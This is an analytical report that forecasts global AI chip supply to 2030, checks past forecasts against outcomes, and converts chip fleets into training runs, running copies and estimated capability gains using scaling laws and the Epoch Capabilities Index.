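The power column uses 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner cites 1,400 W for an H100 and assumes that later chips will be somewhat more efficient. He projects that global AI investment will double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

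Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplies the computing figures for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research by 2027. Dean multiplies 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production by 1.35-fold growth in the performance of each unit of chip area, which gives about 2.25-fold growth a year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents made in the year | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
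| Stock at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| AI data-centre spending | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power for the whole stock | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Dean's unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. For most chips, this gives the same ratio to the H100 as dense 8-bit speed does. Aschenbrenner doesn't state a precision.

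These forecasts use "100 million H100-equivalents" for five different things:

| Source | What the 100 million measures |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median projection | Chips available to one training run by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, requirement | World supply needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP |
| Aschenbrenner, cluster table | One training cluster in about 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner, world table | World shipments in about 2028 |
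| Dean | World stock at the end of 2027 |

Aschenbrenner's cluster would be the hardest to build because it would connect as many chips in one network as Dean expects to exist worldwide three years earlier.

### How the forecasts have done

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H100s sold by Nvidia in 2024 | 1.5–2 million (Epoch AI) | 2.7 million, including H200s |
| TSMC packaging, end of 2025 | 54,000 wafers a month (Epoch AI) | 65,000–75,000 |
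| Growth in dies, 2025 | 30–100% (Epoch AI) | About 90% for Nvidia |
| H100-equivalents sold in 2025 | 11 million (Dean) | 14 million |
| Largest site in 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW (Aschenbrenner) | 1.5 million, 1.2 GW |
| World spending in 2026 | $500 billion (Aschenbrenner), $600 billion (Dean) | Probably over $700 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent, 2026 | $20,000 (Dean) | About $27,000 |
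| Site power per H100-equivalent, 2026 | 700 W (Dean) | About 1,100 W for new chips |

The packaging forecast applies TSMC's announced growth of 60% a year to the 34,000 wafers a month expected at the end of 2024. The figure for growth in dies comes from Epoch AI's sales and spending data. Nvidia sold about 4.0 million dies in 2024 and 7.7 million in 2025, counting each Blackwell chip as two dies.

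Actual AI spending is hard to measure from company budgets, which also cover other things, but it can be estimated from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $430 billion a year, and Aschenbrenner estimates that Nvidia receives a little over 60% of the cost of a cluster. That implies spending of about $700 billion a year on sites with Nvidia chips, not counting sites that use other chips.

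Aschenbrenner's projected clusters have been close in size to the largest real sites. The record in June 2025, 300,000 H100-equivalents, matched his projection, and Epoch AI finds that the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI counts all the chips at a site, whether or not one training run uses them all, so the record is weaker evidence about training clusters. The 2028 projection also looks harder to meet. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion, the 2.3 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin would run about 5 million H100-equivalents, which is half as many as Aschenbrenner projects for 2028, with a quarter of the power.

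Sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You, faster than the 2.25-fold Dean assumed. But each H100-equivalent cost more and used more electricity than Dean expected, so companies had to spend far more to achieve that growth. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100, but it turned out to be four times as fast at 16 bits and 8.8 times as fast at 8 bits.

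The assumptions about what would run short were less accurate. Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, but 3 nm wafers were already limiting them in 2026. Epoch AI considered that Nvidia might outbid phone makers for most of TSMC's best capacity but left this out of its main projection. That now seems to be happening, so AI's share of leading-edge wafers should end up well above 20%. Aschenbrenner expected AI to need about 25% of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity by 2026. AI is taking 1.2 million 3 nm wafers this year, which equals 25% of that capacity without counting Blackwell's 5 nm wafers.

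Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both expected power to be a tighter limit than chips. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts this as a successful prediction and notes that waits for the largest gas turbines reached six years. That judgment is fair for 2024 and 2025, but by May 2026, when Dubach was writing, CNAS had concluded that chips were becoming the tighter limit.

Epoch AI's assumption that one developer would put 80% of its chips into training has not held so far. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 11% of the world's running chips, near the bottom of the 10–40% range, and used only about half of them for research and development of all kinds. OpenAI's share of the world's chips could still rise. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW to more than 10 GW in 2027.

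Overall, the quantity forecasts were about right or too low, but this is only limited evidence that they will stay right until 2030. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies could take wafers from phone makers and pay for data centres out of existing profits. Both reserves are now nearly used up, and how fast supply grows without them will become clear only in later years.

### A worked forecast

The forecast in this part is a new calculation, not a published estimate. It counts dense 8-bit H100-equivalents sold, without subtracting retired chips.

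The stock rose from about 20 million at the end of 2025 to 32 million in mid-2026, which implies sales of 12 million in the first half of the year. That is 46% more than the 8.2 million sold in the second half of 2025, about 4.5 million of which came in the fourth quarter, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If half-year sales rose another 40–60%, sales for the whole of 2026 would reach about 30 million and the stock would reach 50 million. Sales would then be somewhat below the 35 million that 2.5-fold growth would give, but the first Rubins and the jump in Google's TPU supply could push second-half sales higher.

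The three cases differ in how fast annual sales grow after 2026. In the slow case, they grow 1.4-fold a year, roughly what falling prices would allow if budgets stopped growing. In the middle case, they grow 1.8-fold a year, which by 2030 brings them to about half of what Patel's EUV ceiling would allow if every tool were used for AI chips. In the fast case, they keep growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

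| H100-equivalents | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2027 | 42 million | 54 million | 75 million |
| Sold in 2028 | 59 million | 97 million | 188 million |
| Sold in 2029 | 82 million | 175 million | 469 million |
| Sold in 2030 | 115 million | 315 million | 1,170 million |
| Total sold by the end of 2030 | 350 million | 690 million | 1,950 million |
| Cost of 2030's additions, at $9,000 each | $1.0 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
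| Site power for 2030's additions, at 350 W each | 40 GW | 110 GW | 410 GW |

The next step is to estimate the most that each input would allow.

**Factories.** TrendForce expects the supply of server memory and HBM to grow 27% in 2027. Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM as the B300, so output in H100-equivalents depends heavily on how quickly Nvidia switches to Rubin. If Rubins take a third to a half of the HBM, factories could make 80–100 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The low estimate for 2030 assumes AI gets half the capacity of the EUV tools in place by the end of 2029, and the high estimate assumes it gets three-quarters of Patel's full 200 GW. Estimates for the years between assume a constant growth rate.

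For the money limit, the high figures start from TrendForce's $1.5 trillion for 2027, with budgets then growing 25% a year while the price per H100-equivalent falls by the usual amount. In the low figures, budgets stay at $1.5 trillion and expensive memory keeps the price from falling during 2027.

**Power.** The 30 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 need about 33 GW at 1,100 W each. Patel's estimate of 20 GW of new American capacity implies the same world total, if the United States has 72% of the world's chips and cooling adds 20%. In the low figures, companies keep adding 33 GW a year, while in the high figures that amount grows 30% a year. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 750 W in 2027, when sales are a mix of Rubins and older designs, to 350 W in 2030.

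| Most that each input allows, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 80–100 | 120–170 | 180–280 | 260–465 |
| Money | 56–73 | 73–121 | 97–200 | 128–330 |
| Power | 44–57 | 57–96 | 73–161 | 95–270 |
| Lowest | 44–57 | 57–96 | 73–161 | 95–270 |

Adding up the bottom row gives 270–580 million H100-equivalents over the four years, for a total of 320–630 million by the end of 2030.

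The slow case stays within all the ranges. The middle case stays within factory capacity and just about fits the high budgets, but by 2030 it needs 17% more new power than the high figure allows. The fast case exceeds the budgets and the power supply in 2027 and factory capacity in 2028. By 2030 it would need nearly twice as many chips as Patel's ceiling, which assumes every EUV tool is working on AI, and paying for them would take 7–8% of the world's economic output. Growth of 2.5-fold a year therefore can't last until 2030 unless factories, budgets and power all expand much faster than anyone now plans.

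Power is the lowest limit in every year, which seems to contradict CNAS's finding that chips had become the tighter limit. This is probably because the power estimate starts from how much capacity companies connected in 2026. If they were short of chips that year, they could have connected more, and the low figures are too pessimistic.

Published forecasts suggest less capacity than these figures do. Even the low figures imply about 195 GW for AI alone in 2030, and the high ones 330 GW. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites a forecast by the property company JLL of 200 GW for data centres of every kind. Such forecasts have been too low before, but 330 GW would still be an enormous amount to build in four years.

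A reasonable central estimate is 450 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2030, about nine times the total at the end of 2026. The range should be wider than the table's, perhaps 200–700 million. If AI revenue disappointed investors and sales stayed at 30 million a year, the total would be only 170 million. A faster power build-out could make the middle case possible. Even if every chip sold before 2027 had been retired by then, the central estimate would fall by only about a tenth.

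Much of the growth depends on measuring chips by their 8-bit speed. If nearly all the chips sold after 2026 have Rubin's ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed, the 450 million would be only about 230 million when measured by 16-bit speed.

The central estimate is close to the 370 million implied by Epoch AI's 2024 projection, though some of that projection's assumptions have proved wrong. A training run on 100 million H100-equivalents would still need 22% of all the chips sold, more than four times the share that OpenAI's entire research and development used at the end of 2025.

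### The ceiling on Earth

Chip production could in principle grow far beyond 2030 levels. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, estimates that production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth. The estimate multiplies two factors. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share might rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could then raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 100,000. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add a further billion-fold increase.

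This is a limit on energy, not a forecast of what anyone will build. It sets aside regulation, cost and other human constraints, and assumes that AI and robots can build the chip factories. The 3,000-fold increase would require roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It excludes gains in chips' energy efficiency, which Forethought counts separately.

The 44 GW of AI data centres in service in late 2026 draw roughly 1% of the world's electricity, so the first factor, AI's share of electricity, could rise only another 10- to 30-fold. That leaves room for production to grow 30,000- to 100,000-fold. Reaching the upper figure would take about 13 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, or 26 years at 1.56-fold, the rate Nesov's critics suggest for a world where budgets have levelled off.

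## Converting a fleet into training runs and running copies

A fleet of chips can train new models, run existing ones, or do some of each. For training, the conversion is

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Llama 3.1 405B provides a check. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that gives

16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 6.2 million = 4.0e25 FLOP

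The actual figure was about 3.8e25, within about 5% of this result.

The formula also applies to the 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's 2024 projection assigned to a single run. At 8-bit precision, 40% utilisation and 130 days, they would perform

100 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 11.2 million = 9e29 FLOP

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2 |
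| Grok 4, the largest run known in mid-2026 | 5e26 | 25 |
| 12 million H100-equivalents for 130 days | 1.1e29 | 5,500 |
| 100 million H100-equivalents for 130 days | 9e29 | 45,000 |

The run on 12 million H100-equivalents is a more realistic guess for 2030. The central forecast is 450 million H100-equivalents. If one developer used 11% of them, OpenAI's share of the world's running chips in 2025, it would have about 50 million, and putting a quarter of those into one run would take about 12 million. A quarter is generous, given how much of OpenAI's fleet went to inference and experiments.

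The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625. In the central forecast, the stock of chips grows only ninefold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Developers could make runs longer and give each one a larger share of their chips, but those changes are unlikely to make up the 70-fold difference.

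### Utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for parameters from memory or results from other chips. One failed chip can also halt thousands of others until the system replaces it.

The 40% utilisation from Llama 3.1 doesn't apply to every workload. Switching from 16 bits to 8 halves the time an H100 spends on arithmetic but reduces the time it spends waiting by less, so 40% of the 8-bit peak is harder to reach. Precision has a larger effect on Rubin. If the 100 million H100-equivalents were all Rubins and the developer trained at 16 bits, the run would total 2e29 FLOP instead of 9e29. For inference, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses a utilisation of 5–30%.

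### Joining sites into one run

At 350 W each, 100 million H100-equivalents would need 35 GW. That would fill seven 5 GW campuses, the largest size Epoch AI expected by 2030, so a training run that used all the chips would have to span several sites.

Developers can split a training run across sites because training processes data in batches. Each site processes part of a batch and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes, and each site updates its copy of the model before the next batch. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

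The distance between data centres delays each training update. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining the major American data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could make at most 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be the largest that OpenAI used for GPT-4, that would still allow a run of 6e31 FLOP.

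The amount of data is a bigger problem, because the sites exchange an adjustment for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds over a link with a single 2024 network switch, which would cap a 300-day run at 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected links to carry 4–20 petabits (4e15 to 2e16 bits) a second by 2030, using many faster switches per link. That would raise the cap to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

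By a rough calculation, the 9e29 run would just fit into 130 days on the fastest links in Epoch AI's range and take longer on the slowest. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computation between model size and data, the run would train a model of about 87 trillion parameters on 1,700 trillion tokens. Finishing in 130 days would take 29 million updates, or one every 0.39 seconds. The arithmetic for each update would take 0.16 seconds at peak speed, leaving 0.23 seconds for everything else. Exchanging adjustments would take 0.18 seconds over the fastest links and 0.46 seconds over the slowest. Epoch AI thinks developers would lay more fibre, since this would cost little compared with the chips.

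### The latency wall

Even with perfect links between sites, some steps have to happen one after another. Each layer of a neural network needs the previous layer's output. Training then works back through the layers to calculate adjustments to the network. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't start a layer early, and every step adds a small communication delay.

Larger batches help because each pass through the layers processes more tokens. Beyond a "critical batch size", however, adding tokens to a batch improves the model less and less. Larger models also need more sequential steps per batch and more batches, so eventually a run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips it has. Epoch AI estimated that this "latency wall" would cap training runs at between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

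The 9e29 run is less than a third of the lower figure. The top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for chip supply, 5e30 FLOP, could be beyond the wall. Developers might raise this limit with different network layouts, shorter communication delays or training methods that tolerate larger batches.

### Training data

Data may run short before any of these limits matters. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, and that the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 8e28 FLOP. The run on 12 million H100-equivalents would need about 600 trillion tokens, and the 9e29 FLOP run would need more than three times as much text as the indexed web contains.

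Developers can train on the same text more than once and add images, audio and video. Counting both, Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how useful the extra data would be. AI-generated text could add more.

### From a fleet to running copies

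For inference, the conversion is

copies = fleet throughput ÷ tokens per second per copy

Fleet throughput is the number of tokens all the chips together can generate per second. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token.

A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes a request's input, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. Operators overlap the two stages, processing one user's input while writing another's answer. On paper, a rack of 72 GB200s could write more than 600,000 tokens a second this way. Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and lowered the estimate to 400,000. At 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that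 users find acceptable, that gives

400,000 ÷ 35 = 11,400 copies per rack, or 159 per chip

These figures are for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Longer inputs reduce the number of copies sharply, as the totals for all GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 show:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
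| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The copies would use all of those chips, leaving none for training. But 14 million copies is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI's model processes each request's whole input from scratch. An agent sends mostly the same text at every step, and the operator can keep the results in the key-value cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the input in its agent benchmark came from the cache. Caching matters for the total because long agentic sessions now make up most inference traffic, according to the same paper. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

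AgentPerf, the Artificial Analysis benchmark of active agents, does include this kind of reuse. It replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many a system can handle at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 handled 57.5 agents and an H200 handled 1.4. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could have run about 86 million agents. The number is high partly because agents pause while other software runs their code, which frees the chip to serve other agents.

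The GB300 ran 23 agents per H100-equivalent at 8 bits, while the H200 ran 1.4. Estimating a fleet's running copies by multiplying its H100-equivalents by a fixed number can therefore be wrong by a factor of 16. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Artificial Analysis says NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while the tester built the H200 configuration itself.

The choice of model matters just as much. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that all the chips allowed by HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents at once using DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 agents per GB300, that implies 33 million GB300s, or 84 million H100-equivalents, close to the 88–101 million that the limits on factories, money and power allow for those three years. With the most capable models, the same chips would run agents that work as many hours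 as 140–700 million full-time employees. Since agents can work 168 hours a week, that is 33–167 million agents, or one to five per GB300.

An estimate of the number of copies should also include how fast each one runs. Dean expected that in late 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would write as many tokens as 50 million copies running at human speed, but they could finish a long series of steps much sooner when each step depends on the one before.

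### Reusing the chips that trained a model

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. *Counting AGIs* divides available computation by the computation each copy needs. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so at equal utilisation the number of parameters cancels out:

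tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ length of the training run in seconds

For Llama 3.1, this gives 7.5 million tokens a second, or 215,000 copies at 35 tokens a second. If utilisation falls from 40% to 10%, the number of copies drops to about 54,000. On the same assumptions, the fleet for the 9e29 run could run 3.3 million copies. That run uses over 20,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 did, but its fleet could run only about 60 times as many copies because each copy is so much larger.

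### Digital workers and the brain comparison

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for roughly 1e25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100–600 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI combined the token count these figures imply with an estimate from ChatGPT's message counts and got about 19 trillion tokens a day.

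Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first counts the words people think, about 380 a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, mainly because nobody knows how a model's token compares with a human thought in value. By December 2025, OpenAI's inference fleet had nearly doubled, which would raise the estimate to about 13 million if nothing else changed.

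A common shortcut treats each H100 as equal to one human brain, because one estimate of the brain's computing speed is 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as an H100's peak at 16 bits. Dividing OpenAI's 1e25 FLOP a day by the brain's daily total gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times as many.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and a model doesn't need to match it. GPT-5 needs between 1e12 and 5e12 FLOP/s to write at human thinking speed, about 8 tokens a second, which is hundreds of times less than the brain's estimated use. Comparing chips with brains also ignores utilisation and memory, and the result depends on the number format. A Rubin would equal four brains at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

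Counting tokens avoids these problems but doesn't show whether the copies can do a given job, and no number of copies can replace a worker on tasks the model can't do.

### How reasoning and reinforcement learning change the division

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which the two conversions treat as separate uses of a fleet. During a training run, the model uses inference to attempt many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and updates to the parameters make high-scoring attempts more likely.

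For example, suppose the developer trains on every token the model writes. Learning from a token takes three times as much computation as writing it, so writing accounts for a quarter of the computation. But if utilisation is 10% for writing and 40% for learning, writing takes 57% of the chips' time. Average utilisation is then 23%, and assuming 40% for the whole run would overstate its computation by a factor of 1.75. If the developer discarded some attempts instead of training on them, writing's share would be larger still.

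Chips that are good at inference therefore speed up this kind of training too. Chips at distant sites can also help, because a site that only writes attempts doesn't have to exchange adjustments after every batch. But long attempts cause a different delay. An attempt of a million tokens takes eight hours at 35 tokens a second, so a run that waited for each round to finish before starting the next would complete only about 390 rounds in 130 days.

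Models also now write out long reasoning before they answer. Without serving more users, a developer with more chips can let a model reason for longer or try a hard problem many times in parallel, and then train the next model on the best results. OpenAI's even split between inference and research in 2025 probably understates how much of its fleet was running models, because much of its research would also have involved running them.

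## Judging how much capability more hardware buys

The central forecast is that the world will have about nine times as much AI computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Researchers estimate how much capability such an increase would add by measuring how well models predict text and perform on tests.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As developers train with more computation, loss falls along a curve called a scaling law:

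L = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find k and α by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent α of 0.093. They report that Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 in 2022, with different data and a different way of cutting text into tokens. The exponent makes a large difference to the amount of hardware needed:

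| | α = 0.093 | α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| Removable loss left after 10 times the computation | 81% | 70% |
| Removable loss left after 100 times the computation | 65% | 49% |
| Computation needed to halve the removable loss | 1,700 times | 90 times |

With either exponent, each equal proportional improvement requires multiplying the hardware by the same factor. A developer that went from 10,000 chips to 100,000 needs a million to get the same proportional improvement again.

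Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models, so that ten times the computation would go to about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should instead grow equally, each by a factor of 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took about the same computation to train but had four times as many parameters and saw only 300 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later work traced the error in the 2020 advice partly to the small size of the test models.

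Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a model like Llama 3.1 405B a loss of about 1.82, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Using ten times the hardware to do ten times the computation would reduce the other 0.13 to 0.09, which would lower the total loss by 2%, to 1.78.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Lowering the loss from 1.82 to 1.78 raises the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token from 16.2% to 16.9%. But these averages cover all tokens, and most tokens are either easy, such as the end of a common phrase, or impossible to predict, such as a stranger's name. A larger model does better mainly on the small share of tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning, which account for much of what users pay for.

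Errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a task of 100 steps 13% of the time, if it can't correct its mistakes. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Halving the error rate nearly triples the number of tasks completed, and the effect is greater for longer tasks.

A model's loss doesn't show what the model can do, though. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so figures from different developers often aren't comparable. A fall in loss also doesn't show which tasks the model got better at. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in usefulness if only one has been trained to follow instructions, because that training does little to improve its prediction of ordinary text.

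Reinforcement learning widens the gap between loss and ability, because it rewards the model for solving problems rather than for predicting text. Its returns also follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, found that success rates rise along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. A larger fleet would therefore add little capability for a developer whose method is already near its ceiling.

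When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it reported that scores on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time it multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning or for the model's reasoning before each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in ordinary training computation, but with much higher inference costs.

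### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. AI models are rarely evaluated on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

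The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024. Growth in time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

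| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. That would be an unusually fast rise, but part of it may come from revisions. The same page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156, more than a point above its summer score, and Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

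These scores don't show how much of the gain came from hardware, because developers improved their algorithms, collected better data and spent more on computation all at once. Models of different sizes from the same family are more informative. Their developer trained them with nearly the same methods and data, so most of the difference between them comes from computation:

| Models compared | Increase in computation | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
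|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 14 times | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 10 times | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 9 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 6 times | 3.5 | 5 |

The increases in computation were calculated by multiplying each model's parameters by its training tokens. Across the whole Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase added about 8 points. The fall from 11 points to 5 within the family might mean that more hardware adds less capability to the largest models, but the 90% intervals for the two largest overlap, so it could also be noise. None of these models reasons at length.

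The index also allows a rough check on how much reasoning adds. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 5.7 points more than the ordinary version released the same month. At 8 points per tenfold increase in training computation, these gains match those expected from five to seven times as much computation, somewhat less than the tenfold estimate.

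Any index built from benchmarks inherits their faults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found that the share of invalid questions in widely used tests ranged from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another. High scores also may not predict performance on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the index.

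### Separating hardware from algorithms

Comparing models trained with similar computation at different dates shows what changed apart from hardware:

| Model | Released | Training computation | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5e23 FLOP | 110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7e23 FLOP | 115 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8e23 FLOP | 131 |

At 8 points per tenfold increase, the gain from LLaMA-65B to Phi-4 would have taken about 300 times as much computation as LLaMA-65B used, with 2023 methods. But Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text that GPT-4o had written, so some of the computation behind it was OpenAI's and doesn't appear in the table. LLaMA-65B also wasn't trained to follow instructions. The gain therefore reflects better data and knowledge taken from a larger model, as well as better algorithms.

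Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of algorithms by experiment. They measured each improvement by how much less computation the new method needs to match the old one. If 1e20 FLOP with the new method does as well as 1e21 with the old, the gain is tenfold.

They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older versions. No single component accounted for as much as a twofold improvement. The individual gains, including the one from switching to Transformers, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over older networks, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

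The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the standard language networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at the harder target of 2.5. They extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023:

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | Yes |
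| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of computation | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | 3,360 times | |

In logarithmic terms, the two changes whose effects grow with scale account for 88% of the total. At 1e16 FLOP, by contrast, the total could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade.

The gain from a new method can grow with scale if the method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old method has an exponent of 0.07, a new one has 0.093, and both start with the same removable loss. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the old method would need about 10 times as much computation as the new one to match it. After a millionfold increase, it would need about 90 times as much. The measured benefit of a single discovery can therefore keep growing as developers add chips, even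 if they don't improve the method further.

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain over the same period at 22,000-fold. They fitted a trend to hundreds of published models, which grew larger as methods improved, so they could easily have attributed some of the effect of scale to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller. They say the difference could come from better data and tokenisers, from small improvements they didn't test, or from errors in their exponents.

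They extrapolate very far. The largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 14,000 times as many. They also found little published advice on scaling up LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap.

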